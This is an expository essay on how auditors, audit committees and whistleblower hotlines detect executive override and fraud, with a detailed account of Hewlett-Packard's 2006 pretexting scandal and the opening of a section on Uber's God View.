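These are basic failures. In the invented ledger, the third would have hidden the $400,000 entry, and the fourth could have left it on a list that nobody followed up. PCAOB staff do not say how many audits were affected, so it is unclear how common the failures are. The findings concern auditors of smaller companies, not the whole profession. A deficiency means that the auditor did the work badly, whether or not there was a fraud to find.

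Even so, it is discouraging that the problem persists, because journal-entry testing is probably the easiest of the three procedures to specify and check, and auditors have had more than twenty years to learn it. The PCAOB still publishes the original paragraph on selecting entries, which applied to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2002, and the current wording is nearly the same.

Some firms have found sensible remedies. They use software to test completeness and flag entries, and an audit team that does not use it or does not test every flagged entry must consult colleagues, so an auditor who wants to skip an entry has to explain why. Other firms bring in IT specialists or have a second reviewer look at the journal-entry work before the firm issues its report.

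### Looking back at estimates

Many figures in a company's accounts are estimates. For example, a company that sells on credit must estimate how much its customers will never pay and deduct that amount from profit. A manager can change the reported profit by changing an assumption behind that estimate, which leaves no false document, such as a forged invoice, for an auditor to find.

Auditors therefore compare earlier estimates with what happened. Suppose a company expected bad debts of $2 million and $2.1 million in two profitable years, and actual losses were $1.4 million and $1.5 million. In the third year profit is weak, and management expects losses of only $900,000, although customers and sales are much the same. The look-back shows that management overestimated losses by $600,000 in each good year and now expects $600,000 less than the latest actual loss, just when it needs the profit.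 An auditor who saw only the new estimate might take it for optimism. Overestimating losses in good years and underestimating them in weak ones is a common way to smooth earnings, and WorldCom's release of reserves was a cruder version of it.

The PCAOB says the look-back is meant to reveal bias in how managers make estimates now, not to question the auditor's judgments from the previous year, which rested on the information then available. The IAASB places the look-back among the steps for assessing risk, so that an auditor can use the result to plan the rest of the audit.

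If there are signs of bias, the IAASB also requires the auditor to reconsider the estimates as a whole, because each may be defensible on its own even when all of them shift profit in the same direction. If honest errors were independent and equally likely to raise or lower profit, five estimates would all raise it only once in 32 times. Auditors should not take that figure literally, since real errors are often connected. A recession, for example, can make customers default and property lose value in the same year. But when unrelated estimates all shift profit the same way, chance is a hard explanation to accept.

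The IAASB concedes that auditors find it difficult to tell whether a misstated estimate is intentional, and therefore fraud, or an error. A change of method without new circumstances is a warning sign, though managers can usually supply a justification. Overriding controls through estimates is therefore safer for an executive than doing so through the ledger, at least when only a modest improvement in profit is needed.

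### The business reason for unusual transactions

The third procedure concerns real deals that may have a false purpose. Suppose a company sells a warehouse on 29 December, at a large profit, to a buyer the auditor has never heard of. The sale lifts the year's earnings just above the level the company promised its bank. The company has a contract for the sale, and the ledger entry matches it.

The PCAOB requires the auditor to read the documents and see whether they fit management's explanation, check whether the company approved the sale under its own policies, and, if the buyer still owes significant amounts, evaluate whether it can pay. If the buyer borrowed the money from the seller, the company may in effect have sold the warehouse to itself. A secret promise to buy the warehouse back in January would have a similar effect. The auditor can ask the buyer directly about such side agreements,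 including oral ones.

The PCAOB lists other signs that a deal may be hiding fraud, such as needless complexity, undisclosed links between the parties, and managers who care more about the accounting treatment than the economic substance. Enron's Raptors, whose promises to cover losses depended on Enron's own shares, would have matched several. Approval of a deal is weaker evidence of its purpose than these signs are, as the Enron board's waiver for Fastow showed.

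The auditor must also evaluate whether the company has properly accounted for and disclosed the transaction. A sale can have a genuine business purpose and still mislead investors if the accounts leave out the promise to buy the warehouse back.

### What ISA 240 (Revised) changes

The IAASB recently revised the international standard thoroughly. According to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), corporate failures and scandals had led people to question what auditors were doing about fraud. All 16 board members voted for the new text in March 2025, after a consultation that drew 89 responses. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so for a calendar-year company it first applies to the 2027 accounts, which auditors will generally report on in 2028.

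The revised standard keeps the three override procedures. According to the IAASB's fact sheet, *The Auditor’s Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*, the revision strengthens the rules on journal entries, biased estimates and unpredictability. Auditors must obtain evidence that the population of journal entries is complete, select entries from the end of the period, and decide whether to test the rest of the year as well. On digital concealment, the standard's explanatory material describes managers who exploit weak controls over event logs or alter user identities, and it lists "Controls or audit logs being switched off" as a possible sign of fraud.

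Auditors must now design their procedures without favouring evidence that supports management or excluding evidence that contradicts it. Before finishing, they must also check whether their view of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence. The IAASB also removed wording from ISA 240 that might have undermined scepticism. However, a companion standard, ISA 200, still lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them.

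When auditors find or suspect fraud, they must now learn enough about every instance to judge how it affects the audit. They may stop there only if the matter is "clearly inconsequential". For listed companies, auditors must also give fraud more prominence in the part of their report that covers key audit matters, the issues that mattered most in the audit. The IAASB expects that auditors of listed companies will almost always have at least one such matter related to fraud. Investors may learn more from this than from the old standard wording, unless firms use the same stock paragraph about journal entries for every client.

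Audits in the United States will follow a different timetable. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board approved a similar revision, SAS 151, in August 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*). It will apply to periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, though firms may adopt it sooner. AICPA standards cover mainly private companies, so SAS 151 does not replace AS 2401 for listed ones. The PCAOB opened a project, *consideration of fraud in financial statement audit*, to consider whether AS 2401 should change.

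### Materiality, sampling, forgery and fees

Even an auditor who does all this work properly may miss a fraud. PCAOB asks for reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and it defines fraud for audit purposes as an intentional act that results in a material misstatement of the accounts. An auditor of a company with $1 billion in profit will not plan her work around false entries of $30,000. But if she happens to find that a senior manager posted one, IAASB says that such a fraud is ordinarily material whatever the amount, because it raises doubts about everything else the manager has told her.

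The definition also leaves out most override that does not affect the accounts. A chief executive who orders staff to open confidential files may be bypassing an important control, but a financial auditor has little reason to look for such an override if the company's financial statements are accurate.

Sampling limits the audit because auditors inspect the support for only some entries. Software can search a whole ledger in minutes, but someone has to read an invoice, and perhaps visit the factory, to tell whether it was for a repair or a new machine. More filters produce more entries to inspect, and the auditor has a deadline. She could therefore realistically miss the eight small October entries, even though she has all 4,206 entries on her computer.

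Forged evidence is harder to deal with. The PCAOB acknowledges that audits rarely involve authenticating documents and that auditors are not trained to be experts in it. The IAASB requires further investigation when an auditor has reason to believe a document may not be authentic, but a good forgery gives her no such reason. Collusion with outsiders, which prosecutors allege at Wirecard, makes forgery even harder to detect.

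The IAASB wants auditors to keep control of their requests for outside confirmations and to be suspicious of replies from unfamiliar e-mail addresses, so that confirmations are harder to fake. In one of its examples, a bank's reply reveals that a subsidiary's offshore account does not exist.

Finally, the company pays its auditor. Arthur Andersen's advisory fees from Enron are an extreme example of a conflict of interest, but an ordinary audit fee also gives a firm something to lose if it accuses the finance chief of fraud. None of the three procedures removes that incentive, and all of them require judgments it could influence, such as which entries to leave out or whether to accept an explanation. Managers can also put pressure on auditors. The IAASB lists unreasonable deadlines, intimidation of the audit team and a refusal to let auditors meet directors privately among the possible signs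 of fraud.

An auditor who no longer trusts management can consider withdrawing, where the law allows it. Withdrawing protects the audit firm but leaves the same managers in charge. The PCAOB notes that the auditor may then have a duty to tell a successor about possible fraud if the successor asks, and in some circumstances must disclose it to the SEC. While she remains on the audit, she must report any fraud involving senior management directly to the audit committee before she issues her report on the accounts.

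## Audit committees, whistleblower hotlines and tone at the top

The audit committee is the group of directors that oversees financial reporting and the outside auditor. Auditors report fraud by senior managers to this committee, and employees can reach it through a hotline, which is now more often a web form than a telephone line. Both routes are meant to bypass everyone the chief executive manages and inform people who can discipline her. Whether employees use the hotline depends partly on "tone at the top", the standard of conduct that leaders set by what they do and tolerate.

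### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an independent audit committee, rather than management, must appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor, according to EY's *SOX at 15* (2017). FindLaw's *SEC Proposes Rules Requiring Listing Standards for Audit Committee Independence and Powers* states that the auditor also reports directly to the committee. A finance chief who dislikes an auditor's questions can therefore complain about the firm but can't replace it herself.

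"Independent" has a narrow meaning here. Under the text reprinted in Fulcrum's *Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley*, committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company on top of their pay as directors. They also may not be "affiliated persons", which broadly means people who control the company or are under its control. An old friend of the chief executive can pass this test.

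The U.S. Code requires the audit committee to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing, and employees must be able to submit complaints confidentially and anonymously. It also lets the committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and requires the company to pay them whatever the committee decides is appropriate. Without the funding requirement, a chief executive could stop an investigation by refusing to fund it.

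Chief executives and finance chiefs must also certify the company's financial reports. Among other things, they must state that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud involving management. An executive who is committing fraud is very unlikely to admit it there, but the requirement makes it harder for her to claim later that she was not responsible for the accounts. It also means that an honest finance chief who knows what the chief executive has done must either report it or sign a false statement.

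A listed company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior officers, and must promptly announce any waiver it grants them. This second requirement applies only to executives who ask for permission. Enron might have had to announce its waiver for Fastow, but its code already allowed for exceptions, and a company could argue that using such a clause is not a waiver.

The Act also forbids listed companies to dismiss, demote or harass employees for reporting suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who suffers reprisals must first take her case to the Department of Labor. She may eventually get her job back, but she has to manage without it in the meantime.

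It is hard to say how much the Act has reduced override. The American Accounting Association (2017) publicised a study which found that reports on internal control under section 404(b) of the Act may give early warning of fraud. Sceptics had argued that top managers could override even the best controls. The study and the sceptics may both be right, since a company with weak controls may also have managers who don't care much about them.

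The complaint rules cover only accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. A report that a chief executive had misused an AI model would fall outside them unless it concerned one of those subjects.

### The AICPA's advice to audit committees

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) updated its 2005 pamphlet on override in 2016, and Inland Empire Utilities Agency's *Audit Committee Package* (2017) reprints the new text for the California water agency's directors. The guidance has no official status because it represents only the views of an AICPA task force, but it recommends six actions and is much more specific than the Act about what a committee should do.

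The first is scepticism. Directors should set aside their beliefs about managers' integrity, because override is usually committed by "good executives gone bad" rather than by people who were always dishonest. The task force thinks scepticism can deter override if managers see it. Setting those beliefs aside is hard for directors who may have chosen the chief executive.

Second, directors should understand the business well enough to know what drives its earnings and what managers plan to do if results fall short. A company that is missing its sales target can legitimately cut prices or hire more salespeople. If profit recovers without either step, a director who knows the plan can ask why. The task force also wants directors to challenge unrealistic budgets early and to learn which targets determine managers' bonuses.

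The third action is for the committee to brainstorm how managers could commit fraud and hide it, with managers out of the room for at least part of the session. Everyone should contribute before the group decides which ideas matter, so that one dominant director does not steer the discussion. The committee then ranks the risks by likelihood and possible damage.

Fourth, the committee should use the code of conduct as a benchmark for the company's culture. It can look at employee surveys and comments from customers and suppliers, and ask whether employees know the code and believe managers follow it.

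The fifth action is a strong whistleblower programme. The task force calls it essential that every complaint involving senior management goes to the committee automatically and directly, with no filtering by managers or other staff. It wants internal auditors to test whether this happens, and suggests also opening the hotline to suppliers and customers.

Finally, directors should build a network of informants beyond senior management. They should meet the head of internal audit privately at every committee meeting and have the final say on dismissing or transferring senior internal auditors. At Inland Empire, the committee also appraises the manager of internal audit and recommends pay rises for the manager. Other useful contacts include the general counsel, the heads of business units, and the human resources department, which sees resignation letters and conducts exit interviews.

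The task force believes that managers one or two levels below the top are the most likely to know about override. Enron's treasurer was at roughly this level, but he complained to the president instead of the directors.

This last action is probably the most useful of the six. A chief executive can rehearse a presentation with her finance chief, but she will find it harder to get a dozen people in different departments to give consistent false answers. The action is also awkward, and the task force warns directors not to damage relations with managers by signalling mistrust. Regular meetings would help, because a director who has lunch with the treasurer every quarter will not attract notice when the treasurer has something alarming to mention.

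### A complaint about the chief executive

Suppose an accountant at a listed machinery company sees a private letter in which the chief executive promises a distributor that it may return $6 million of machines in January. The company has already counted the shipment as December revenue. She reports the letter anonymously on the company's hotline, a web form run by an outside vendor. Management could intercept the complaint at six points:

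| Stage | What should happen | How management could intercept the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The accountant knows about the form and trusts it | Managers barely advertise the hotline, or let staff believe that the company can trace reports |
| Routing | The vendor sends the complaint straight to the head of the audit committee | Managers have told the vendor to send everything to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive |
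| Sorting | The committee reads the accountant's own words | The compliance office labels the matter a commercial dispute, or reduces it to one line in a quarterly summary |
| Hiring | The committee chooses lawyers who do no other work for the company | The chief executive recommends the firm that usually advises her |
| Gathering evidence | The lawyers copy e-mails and files before she hears of the investigation | She has the letter destroyed and warns the distributor |
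| Deciding | Independent directors question the lawyers without her | She obtains the draft report and gives the directors her version first |

Even if each stage independently had a 90 percent chance of working, the complaint would get through all six only about 53 percent of the time. The 90 percent figure is invented, but a company can have sensible arrangements at every stage and still lose a large share of its complaints this way.

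Interception at the first three stages is the most dangerous because the committee never learns there was something to investigate. If the letter disappears later, the lawyers at least know it existed. The committee can check for missing complaints by getting a count of all complaints directly from the vendor and comparing it with the number it has received, much as an auditor checks that a list of journal entries is complete. Internal auditors could also submit a fictitious complaint about the chief executive to see where it goes. Neither test would detect complaints that employees were too frightened to make.

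Companies can easily find good procedures to copy. Wachtell Lipton's *Audit Committee Guide 2024* (2024), a law firm's handbook, includes a model set for whistleblower complaints. But Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) points out that neither the Act nor the rules under it specify what a committee must do with a complaint it receives. A committee may have fully followed its written procedure even if it only filed the accountant's report and asked the chief executive for an explanation.

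The choice of lawyers matters for the same reason. Enron's chairman and general counsel chose the lawyers who investigated Sherron Watkins's warning. An audit committee can now hire a different firm at the company's expense and decide what that firm will examine.

People who report anonymously can still be identified. If only four people have seen the letter to the distributor, the chief executive can probably guess who reported it. Lawyers may also reveal the source if their request for the letter is too specific, so they would do better to request all correspondence with the company's largest distributors. They may need to ask the accountant questions too, and for that they need a form that lets her reply without giving her name.

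### How tips expose fraud

The best-known figures come from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey in which members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories that they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the detection of 43 percent of the frauds, internal audit 15 percent and management review 13 percent. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent.

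In the 2026 figures, tips detected 43 percent of frauds and 55 percent of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips detected about 24 percent of frauds. The AICPA task force claimed in 2016 that employees' tips detect more than 40 percent, which on the 2026 figures is about right for tips from everyone. Employees' tips still detect more frauds than any other single source, but customers and vendors also send many tips, which is a good reason to let outsiders use the hotline. In the machinery company, someone at the distributor might be more willing than the accountant to mention the letter.

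Victim organisations with a hotline had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without one, and their frauds typically lasted 12 months instead of 17. The difference was smaller for independent audit committees, with a median loss of $100,000 for victims that had one and $125,000 for those that didn't. The survey can't establish that hotlines caused the one-third difference in losses, because organisations with hotlines differ from the others in many ways. For example, 85 percent of organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, but only 24 percent of smaller ones did.

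All 18 of the controls that ACFE examined were associated with lower losses. Employee support programmes were associated with a 36 percent reduction, slightly more than hotlines. The more likely explanation is that well-run organisations tend to have both a hotline and a support programme, and lose less money for other reasons too, though support programmes may prevent some fraud by helping employees with debts or addictions.

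ACFE appears to overstate even the correlation between fraud training and employee tips. It reports that employees whose organisations gave fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, and that 71 percent of employee whistleblowers had such training while 29 percent did not. But 67 percent of the victim organisations trained their employees, so about 67 percent of whistleblowers should have had training even if it made no difference. On these figures, trained employees were closer to 1.2 times as likely to submit such a tip.

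The survey is also weaker evidence about chief executives than about fraud in general. Owners and executives committed only 16 percent of the frauds, though their median loss was $475,000, against $50,000 for employees, and their frauds took 23 months to detect instead of eight. Most of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and only 6 percent involved false financial statements, the usual aim of override in accounting. The survey also excludes frauds that nobody discovered and those that a company settled without calling in an investigator. The 43 percent therefore does not measure a chief executive's chance of being reported.

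After discovering a fraud, organisations alerted management in 64 percent of cases, the board in 25 percent and an independent audit committee in 13 percent, although 69 percent had such a committee. Alerting management is reasonable when a warehouse clerk is stealing, since his managers are the people who need to know. But many organisations seem to send bad news to management by habit, and an investigator who suspects the chief executive has to remember to report to someone outside management.

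Ordinary audits are worse than hotlines at finding fraud by this measure. In the 2016 edition of the survey, almost 82 percent of the victims had outside audits of their accounts, but those audits detected less than 4 percent of the frauds. This is partly to be expected, because most thefts are too small to be material.

### Measuring tone at the top

ACFE asked its investigators to name the main weakness that allowed each fraud. They chose "poor tone at the top" in 7 percent of all cases, but in 20 percent of frauds committed by an owner or executive. They chose override of existing controls in 19 percent of all cases.

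The 20 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because an investigator who has just established that the chief executive stole from the company will naturally think she set a bad example. A study of whether tone predicts fraud would have to measure tone before anyone knew about the fraud, and include companies where none occurred.

Employee surveys, which the AICPA recommends, avoid the problem of hindsight, but they only measure what employees believe about their leaders. A charming chief executive may score well with the thousands of employees who have never had to refuse an order from her. Five frightened people in the accounting department may be the only ones who know about the false entries, and their answers will hardly affect a company-wide average. They may also doubt that the survey is anonymous, particularly if it asks for their department.

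Directors can learn even less from a written code of conduct. In the 2026 survey, 88 percent of the victims had one, as Enron did. Victims with a code lost half as much as those without one, but this comparison has the same problem as the one for hotlines.

A committee would learn more from what happened when someone said no to a senior manager. It could ask how many exceptions to the rules executives requested last year, how many were refused, and what happened to the people who refused them. If an accountant rejected the chief executive's expense claim in March and still has her job and her bonus in December, other employees will probably conclude that they can refuse too. They are more likely to remember such an episode than a speech about values. The Minnesota State Auditor similarly recommends a culture in which people practise integrity every day.

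### Directors who depend on the chief executive

The main objection to all these arrangements is that they ultimately depend on directors, who get most of their information from managers and sometimes owe them their seats. A director may spend a few days each quarter on a company where the chief executive works every day, and reads papers that the chief executive's staff wrote. If the chief executive influences nominations, the director also knows that a reputation for making trouble could lead to losing the seat. ASIS International's *Tips for Tightening Fraud Controls* (2006), a trade article for security managers, blames "huge fraud losses" on boards and audit committees that deferred to management and were reluctant or unable to investigate overrides.

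Defenders of audit committees can reply that the law now gives the committees their own sources of information. The committees oversee the auditor, receive complaints and can hire lawyers without asking the chief executive. A KPMG partner quoted in the same article said some of the largest corporations had begun explicitly telling their committees to look for overrides that could put false information in the accounts. A committee with that instruction can start asking questions without accusing anyone.

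This addresses the problem of information better than the problem of loyalty. Powers to investigate don't help if directors, like Enron's, don't use them. A written complaint gives directors somewhat more reason to act, because it proves they were told, and a director who ignores it may have to explain why in court. So it is safer to send complaints to the whole committee than to its chair alone.

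A whistleblower hotline to the audit committee doesn't help much if the chief executive is also a founder with enough votes to replace the board. Every independent director may believe a complaint and still expect to be removed for acting on it. Employees seem to understand that reporting inside the company has limits. In ACFE's 2016 survey, when the suspect was an executive or upper manager, 22.2 percent of whistleblowers went to the board or audit committee, 20.4 percent to law enforcement or a regulator, and 18.5 percent to an executive.

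## Hewlett-Packard's pretexting scandal

Complaints about a chief executive are supposed to go to the board, but at Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer maker, the scandal began within the board. Directors wanted to know which of them was talking to the press, so in 2005 the chair, Patricia Dunn, started an inquiry. It eventually identified a director, but investigators working for HP had tricked telephone companies into handing over the private call records of directors, journalists and some of their relatives, a practice known as pretexting.

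The fullest public record is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the transcript of a hearing on 28 September 2006. Members of Congress read out many of HP's internal e-mails at the hearing. The people who had run the inquiry refused to testify, and Dunn disputed what some of them had told HP's lawyers.

### Two inquiries into boardroom leaks

HP had a lawful reason to look for the source of the boardroom leaks. Leaks can move share prices, and directors who expect to read their words in a newspaper will stop speaking frankly. In January 2005 the board had Larry Sonsini, an outside lawyer for HP, ask each director about the leaks, and nobody confessed.

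Dunn became non-executive chair soon afterwards, so she led the board but managed nobody in the company. She testified that seven of the nine directors told her individually that stopping the leaks should be her top priority after finding a new chief executive, but the board never voted on it.

Dunn had no staff, so she went to Bob Wayman, the finance chief and acting chief executive, who supervised the legal and security departments. He referred her to the head of global security, who referred her to Ronald DeLia, a private investigator. She understood that DeLia had worked almost exclusively for HP for eight or nine years. They called the first inquiry Project Kona because Dunn was on holiday in Kona when DeLia asked her for a code name. It ran from April to August 2005 and did not find the source of the leaks.

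New leaks appeared in January 2006, and Dunn said one may have moved another listed company's share price by as much as 8 percent. She and the new chief executive, Mark Hurd, agreed to investigate again. Dunn said she recommended an outside firm such as Kroll, but that the general counsel, Ann Baskins, felt strongly that Kevin Hunsaker should run the inquiry. Hunsaker, who was the lawyer in charge of ethics at HP and reported to Baskins, kept DeLia on. Joe Barton, the chairman of the House committee, understood that HP put a lawyer in charge so that attorney-client privilege would protect the work from disclosure.

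### Phone records, surveillance and an invented employee

HP could lawfully search much material. Fred Adler, an investigator in its IT security group, explained that employees sign an agreement giving the company access to data on its network, including company telephone records, and that he could open those records when specifically authorised. But if a director calls a reporter from a home telephone, only the telephone company has a record of the call.

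DeLia ordered such records from a firm called Action Research Group, which obtained them from smaller subcontractors. According to documents the committee collected, one subcontractor sent the firm call records for the wife of George Keyworth, a director, and for the couple's home line and fax machine. Another sent three pages listing a reporter's calls for all of January 2006.

To get a person's call records, someone called the telephone company and pretended to be that customer. Baskins's handwritten notes from June 2005 describe calling the carriers under a pretext and give the example "I didn't make the call". The caller apparently posed as a customer disputing a charge. Call records show whom a person called, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. They would show a director's calls to a journalist, and also his private calls, such as those to his doctor.

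Committee members counted seven directors (including Dunn), nine journalists and two HP employees among the targets, as well as relatives.

The investigators also watched people. A presentation prepared for Dunn in February 2006 listed surveillance of Keyworth at a speech in Colorado and a preliminary survey of key subjects' rubbish. It also mentioned a study of whether undercover clerical workers could be placed in the San Francisco offices of the Wall Street Journal and CNET, a technology news site. Dunn testified that she had concentrated on the pages about who the leaker might be and did not believe she had seen the newsroom proposal.

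She did know about "Jacob", a fictitious disgruntled employee. Posing as Jacob, the team e-mailed Dawn Kawamoto, a CNET reporter, from an untraceable account. Hunsaker then drafted a message with false inside information and an attachment that would notify the team whenever somebody opened it. If Kawamoto forwarded the attachment to her source for comment, the team would learn the internet address of the computer he opened it on.

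The tracer could have produced only weak evidence. Adler, who had proposed it, said that at best it would have pointed to a customer of a large internet provider somewhere in northern California. He had used the same tool a dozen or two dozen times at HP, for purposes such as tracing stolen products, but to his knowledge he had never before used it to find a leak. His managers had approved it as an investigative tool, and he still considered it legal.

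Hunsaker wrote that the team needed approval from Baskins, Hurd and Dunn before going ahead. Dunn replied that the draft was "very clever" and that Hurd should approve anything people outside HP might see. In written testimony, Hurd acknowledged approving the content of the e-mail but did not recall approving the tracer.

### Assurances from the people doing the work

Some HP staff objected. On 7 February 2006 Vincent Nye, one of the investigators, wrote to his manager, Anthony Gentilucci, that the way DeLia obtained phone records was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal". He asked the team to stop at once and discard the information. Adler took the same concern to his manager, Timothy O'Neill, whose reporting line met Gentilucci's only at the chief executive. O'Neill raised it with Gentilucci and Hunsaker, and was told that at least two lawyers had reviewed the methods and found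 them legal.

Two employees spoke up and a manager in a separate reporting line took them seriously, but the complaint failed because Hunsaker, who was responsible for ethics, was also running the inquiry. Eight days earlier, Gentilucci had explained to Hunsaker that the investigators called telephone operators "under some ruse" and that he considered this "on the edge, but above board". Hunsaker had replied, "I shouldn't have asked." When asked why he had not gone higher, Adler began to explain that Hurd, Dunn or Baskins would immediately have gone back to somebody (apparently Hunsaker, from the context), but a congresswoman cut him off.

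The legal advice was no more independent. Dunn relied on Baskins and on Hunsaker's written statement that every method was lawful. Baskins, as Dunn understood it, relied on Hunsaker. HP's legal team had consulted an outside lawyer, but Sonsini later learned that this was John Kiernan, the lawyer for HP's contractor, DeLia. Ed Whitfield, who chaired the hearing, said Kiernan's was the only legal opinion the committee had found on whether DeLia's work was lawful, and that a law clerk had written it. Dunn said there was another memo, which HP had not produced.

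The report might still have alarmed a reader who was paying attention to the methods. The draft of 10 March 2006, which went to Dunn, Hurd and Baskins, described the third-party phone records and the undercover e-mails. Two of the three had commissioned the second inquiry, and the third supervised the man who wrote the report. Dunn said she had focused on the results. Sonsini received a copy in April and noticed a footnote claiming that the methods were lawful. He asked Baskins about it and accepted her assurance, because HP had asked him to advise on what to do about Keyworth, not to examine the investigation.

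This failure differed from the false entries at WorldCom. Dunn did not order anyone to break a rule, and she says she asked for HP's normal procedure. HP apparently had no rule requiring someone outside an inquiry to approve its methods, so that part of the failure is better described as a missing control. HP did have a complaint route, but Hunsaker's position made it ineffective. For Nye and Adler, the effect was much the same as override, whatever Hunsaker's motives were.

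### Tom Perkins's resignation and the SEC filing

The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2007) describes the board meeting of 18 May 2006, at which the head of the audit committee presented the findings. After some discussion, the directors learned that Keyworth was the source. He explained himself and left the room. The others voted by secret ballot to ask him to resign, but he declined. Tom Perkins, a venture capitalist who chaired the board's nominating and governance committee, then resigned and walked out.

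Perkins objected because he believed Dunn had agreed that the two of them would speak to the culprit privately, get a promise that it would not happen again, and tell the board the matter was closed without naming anyone. Dunn denied agreeing to this. Perkins was not objecting to pretexting, and Dunn testified that nobody at the meeting questioned how the investigators had gathered their evidence.

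A listed company must report a director's resignation to the SEC on a form called an 8-K. If the director left over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must also describe the disagreement. HP's filing of 22 May gave no reason for Perkins's resignation. Its lawyers had concluded that his quarrel was with Dunn, not the company, and Sonsini testified that Perkins had told him this before the filing. But the SEC concluded that the quarrel was about how the board governed itself and how HP handled sensitive information, so HP should have disclosed it to investors.

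In June Perkins pressed Sonsini again about the inquiry, having heard from his own lawyer that the methods might be illegal. Sonsini asked Baskins and Hunsaker for written accounts and passed on their view that the work had been "well done and within legal limits". At the board's request, Sonsini's firm began its own investigation on 9 August, and in about two weeks it concluded that the methods might well have violated a California law against obtaining a utility's customer records by false pretences. Sonsini later agreed that parts of his message to Perkins, such as a statement that there had been no secret spying, conflicted with what his firm discovered.

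HP disclosed the circumstances of the resignation on 6 September, after Perkins and SEC staff began questioning the earlier filing. The scandal became public largely because a director had quit over something else and kept pursuing the matter. A less persistent director, or one with more to lose, might have accepted Sonsini's June e-mail.

### Dunn's defence

At the hearing, Dunn said that she did not accept personal responsibility. Her case was stronger than its reception there suggested. Most of the board had asked for the inquiry, and she had sought assurances throughout that it was legal. If HP had hired an outside firm, as she suggested, Hunsaker would not have been vouching for his own inquiry. The investigation also targeted her, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that she was spying on her enemies. Directors cannot check everything themselves, and she argued that corporate governance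 depends on their being able to rely on reasonable statements from management.

Dunn also pointed out that every director was a suspect, and that a suspect who knows how an investigation works can evade it. She therefore told the board at its regular meetings that an inquiry was under way, but withheld the details.

Dunn's account of what she knew is more doubtful, though the record is inconclusive. She testified that she had thought phone records were publicly available and did not understand until the summer of 2006 that pretexting involved impersonation. DeLia told Sonsini's firm he had no doubt that he had discussed impersonation with her in 2005. The firm's notes of Dunn's own interview record that she thought someone had probably told her false pretences might be used. Dunn disputed both, pointing out that she was under oath and DeLia was not, and that nobody had let her check the notes.

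But Dunn's defence is weakest on Jacob, because no one disputes that she knew about it. She saw a plan to deceive a journalist, felt some concern, and referred it to Hurd because she did not think approving methods was her job. Hurd approved the wording, but neither of them took responsibility for deciding whether HP should deceive a journalist at all.

### Resignations and an unsettled law

Dunn resigned on 22 September 2006 at the board's request. JURIST's *HP braces for ‘pretexting’ hearing after board chair resigns* (2006) reported that Hurd would replace her and that HP had hired a former prosecutor, Bart Schwartz, to review its standards of conduct. Hurd then led both the company and the board that was supposed to oversee him, so HP had one fewer check on its chief executive.

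Hunsaker and Gentilucci left in the week of the hearing, and Baskins resigned on the morning it was held. All three, along with DeLia and six people from the firms that supplied the phone records, invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal* (Gordon, 2006) lists Dunn, two other directors and at least three senior executives among those the affair had brought down. Hurd apologised for the tactics, but neither he nor Dunn would take the blame.

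In May 2007 the SEC ordered HP not to break the disclosure rule again. HP admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine (Parloff, 2007, *HP settles with SEC in dispute arising from leak probe*). The order dealt only with what HP had told investors about Perkins, so the same inquiry followed by an accurate 8-K would not have broken the rule.

Lawyers disagreed about whether pretexting for phone records was already a federal offence. Sonsini thought federal law specifically banned it only for financial institutions, though particular methods might break other laws. Representative Edward Markey insisted that existing consumer and telecommunications law already prohibited it, and the FBI had testified in June that there were compelling reasons to think it violated federal law. In March the House committee had unanimously approved a bill to remove the doubt. The House scheduled a vote for 2 May, then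 dropped it without explanation, and had not voted by the day of the hearing.

### A check on the people who open the records

Barton said that, as chairman, he could obtain Dunn's phone records only by signing a formal subpoena and getting the agreement of John Dingell, the senior member of the opposing party. Dingell did not work for Barton and would have been glad to expose an abuse. Nobody at HP was in a similar position to check Dunn, Baskins or Hunsaker.

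A chair who investigates fellow directors cannot ask the whole board for permission, since the suspect would have a vote. She could instead ask someone outside the group of suspects, such as a retired judge or a law firm that does no other work for the company. This outsider would approve in writing whose records the investigators may open, for what period and by what method, and would hear any complaints from the investigators' staff. Waiting a day or two for approval would hardly have delayed HP's second inquiry, which took about two months to produce a draft.

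The same problem would arise at an AI developer that gave its directors access to the chief executive's usage log. They might open it to investigate a suspected abuse, or to find out what she thinks of them before they vote on her pay. The developer could limit this power by sealing the log until a condition set in advance is met. Such a limit is needed more than it was at HP, because call records show only that two people spoke, while a usage log may contain every word the chief executive typed.

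## Uber's God View and executives' access to customer data

Hewlett-Packard's investigators had to deceive telephone companies to find out whom a journalist had called, but Uber, the ride-hailing company, already had detailed records of the movements of journalists who used its app. In November 2014 the press reported that an Uber manager had tracked a reporter's ride, and Uber announced that specialists were closely monitoring staff access to customers' data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, later alleged that Uber's claim about monitoring was untrue.

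### What God View showed

God View was an internal tool that showed a city from above, with Uber's cars and waiting customers in real time, and identified the passengers. According to Talking Points Memo's *Uber Investigating Executive Who Tracked Buzzfeed Reporter*, two former employees said that corporate staff, but not drivers, had easy access to it.

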